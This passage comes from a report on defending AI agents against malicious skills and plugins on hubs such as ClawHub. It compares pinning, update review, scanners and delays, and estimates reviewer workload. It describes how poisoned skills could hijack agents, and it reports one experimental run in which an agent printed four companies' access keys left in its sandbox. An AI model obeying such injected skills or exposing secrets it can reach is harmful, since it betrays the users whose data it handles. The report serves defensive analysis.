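The gate's perfect score is unsurprising, since a filter that refuses a listed address should refuse it every time. The experiment doesn't show how much harm an agent could do through addresses that the gate allows. It also can't show whether the rules file helps by itself, because an error in Dhuri's script left the gate on in the runs meant to test the file alone. Dhuri deliberately switched off the agents' permission prompts, so their effect is unknown too.

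Dhuri's experiment also showed, by accident, that a sandbox does not protect secrets its owner leaves inside it. The set-up left four companies' access keys within reach of every agent, and one run printed all four. No agent misused another company's key, but a malicious skill would have.

### What anyone has measured

No published study seems to have compared users who pin with users who don't, or hubs that review updates with hubs that leave them to scanners. The table lists the kind of change each rule can address and the evidence for it.

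| Rule | New version | Outside content | New owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning with a checked match | Keeps it out until the user updates | No effect | Keeps their changes out until the user updates | Argument from cases |
| Review of every update | Catches what reviewers notice | No effect if the files stay the same | Catches what reviewers notice | Reviewer experiments, none of them on skill updates |
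| Copying in outside instructions | No effect | Removes the dependence, except for data | No effect | Argument from AIR's test |
| Signed records of origin | Show who published it | No effect | Show a change of signer | Argument from cases |
| Rescanning | Catches what the scanner recognises | Works only if the scanner follows links | Same as for a new version | Detector benchmarks and one vendor's case |
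| Removal and notice | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | A few removal times, nothing on notice |
| Limits on a loaded skill | Reduce the harm | Reduce the harm | Reduce the harm | One small experiment |

ClawHub keeps every version of a skill, so it could measure the value of pinning from its own records. It could check what share of the skills it removed as malicious had a harmless earlier version, since a pin could have protected existing users in those cases. Judging by ClawHavoc, that share may be low for mass uploads. But a patient attacker needs a harmless period to build trust, so pinning and update review should matter more against that kind of attack than the overall share suggests.

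### Missed fixes and extra work

Users who pin versions also miss security fixes. For example, a company that had pinned Claude Code itself to a reviewed version from May would have kept the Plugin4Shell flaw, which made its plugin pins unreliable. Enyedi cites Log4j, a widely used logging library with a 2021 flaw that attackers exploited for years after a fix was available.

Restricting changes after approval probably does less harm for skills that contain only prose, since they have no code to patch. They can still need a fix, for instance when an author notices that an instruction exposes private files.

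A compromise is to accept updates after a delay, in the hope that someone else finds the problem first. How long a delay would have been needed varies enormously:

| Attack | Time from the harmful change to its discovery |
|---|---|
| Python packages by the Paperclip attacker | Under 2 hours |
| WordPress plugin | Under 2 hours |
| Paperclip clones | About 3 weeks |
| XZ Utils | 34 days |
| event-stream | 78 days |

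Waiting one day would have been enough to stop the WordPress plugin and the Python packages, which specialists were watching closely, but not the skills. Until specialists watch hubs as closely, a user would have to wait a month or more, which would delay genuine security fixes by just as long. A hub could let authors mark an update as an urgent fix and have a person review it first, although attackers would use the label too.

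Reviewing every update on a large hub would take many reviewers. If each of the 67,453 skills in the ClawHub study had one update a month and each update took five minutes to review, the work would take about 5,600 hours a month, or roughly 37 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the most downloaded tenth would take about four people, but the other skills would have to rely on scanners and on limits in the agent, and attackers would have a reason to stay just below the cut-off.

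A single project has a much easier job, because its maintainers already approve each edit and can read an outside page once, then copy in the part they need. Most of the work in the first month would be finding out which skills and plugins the project's agents load, and from whose repositories.
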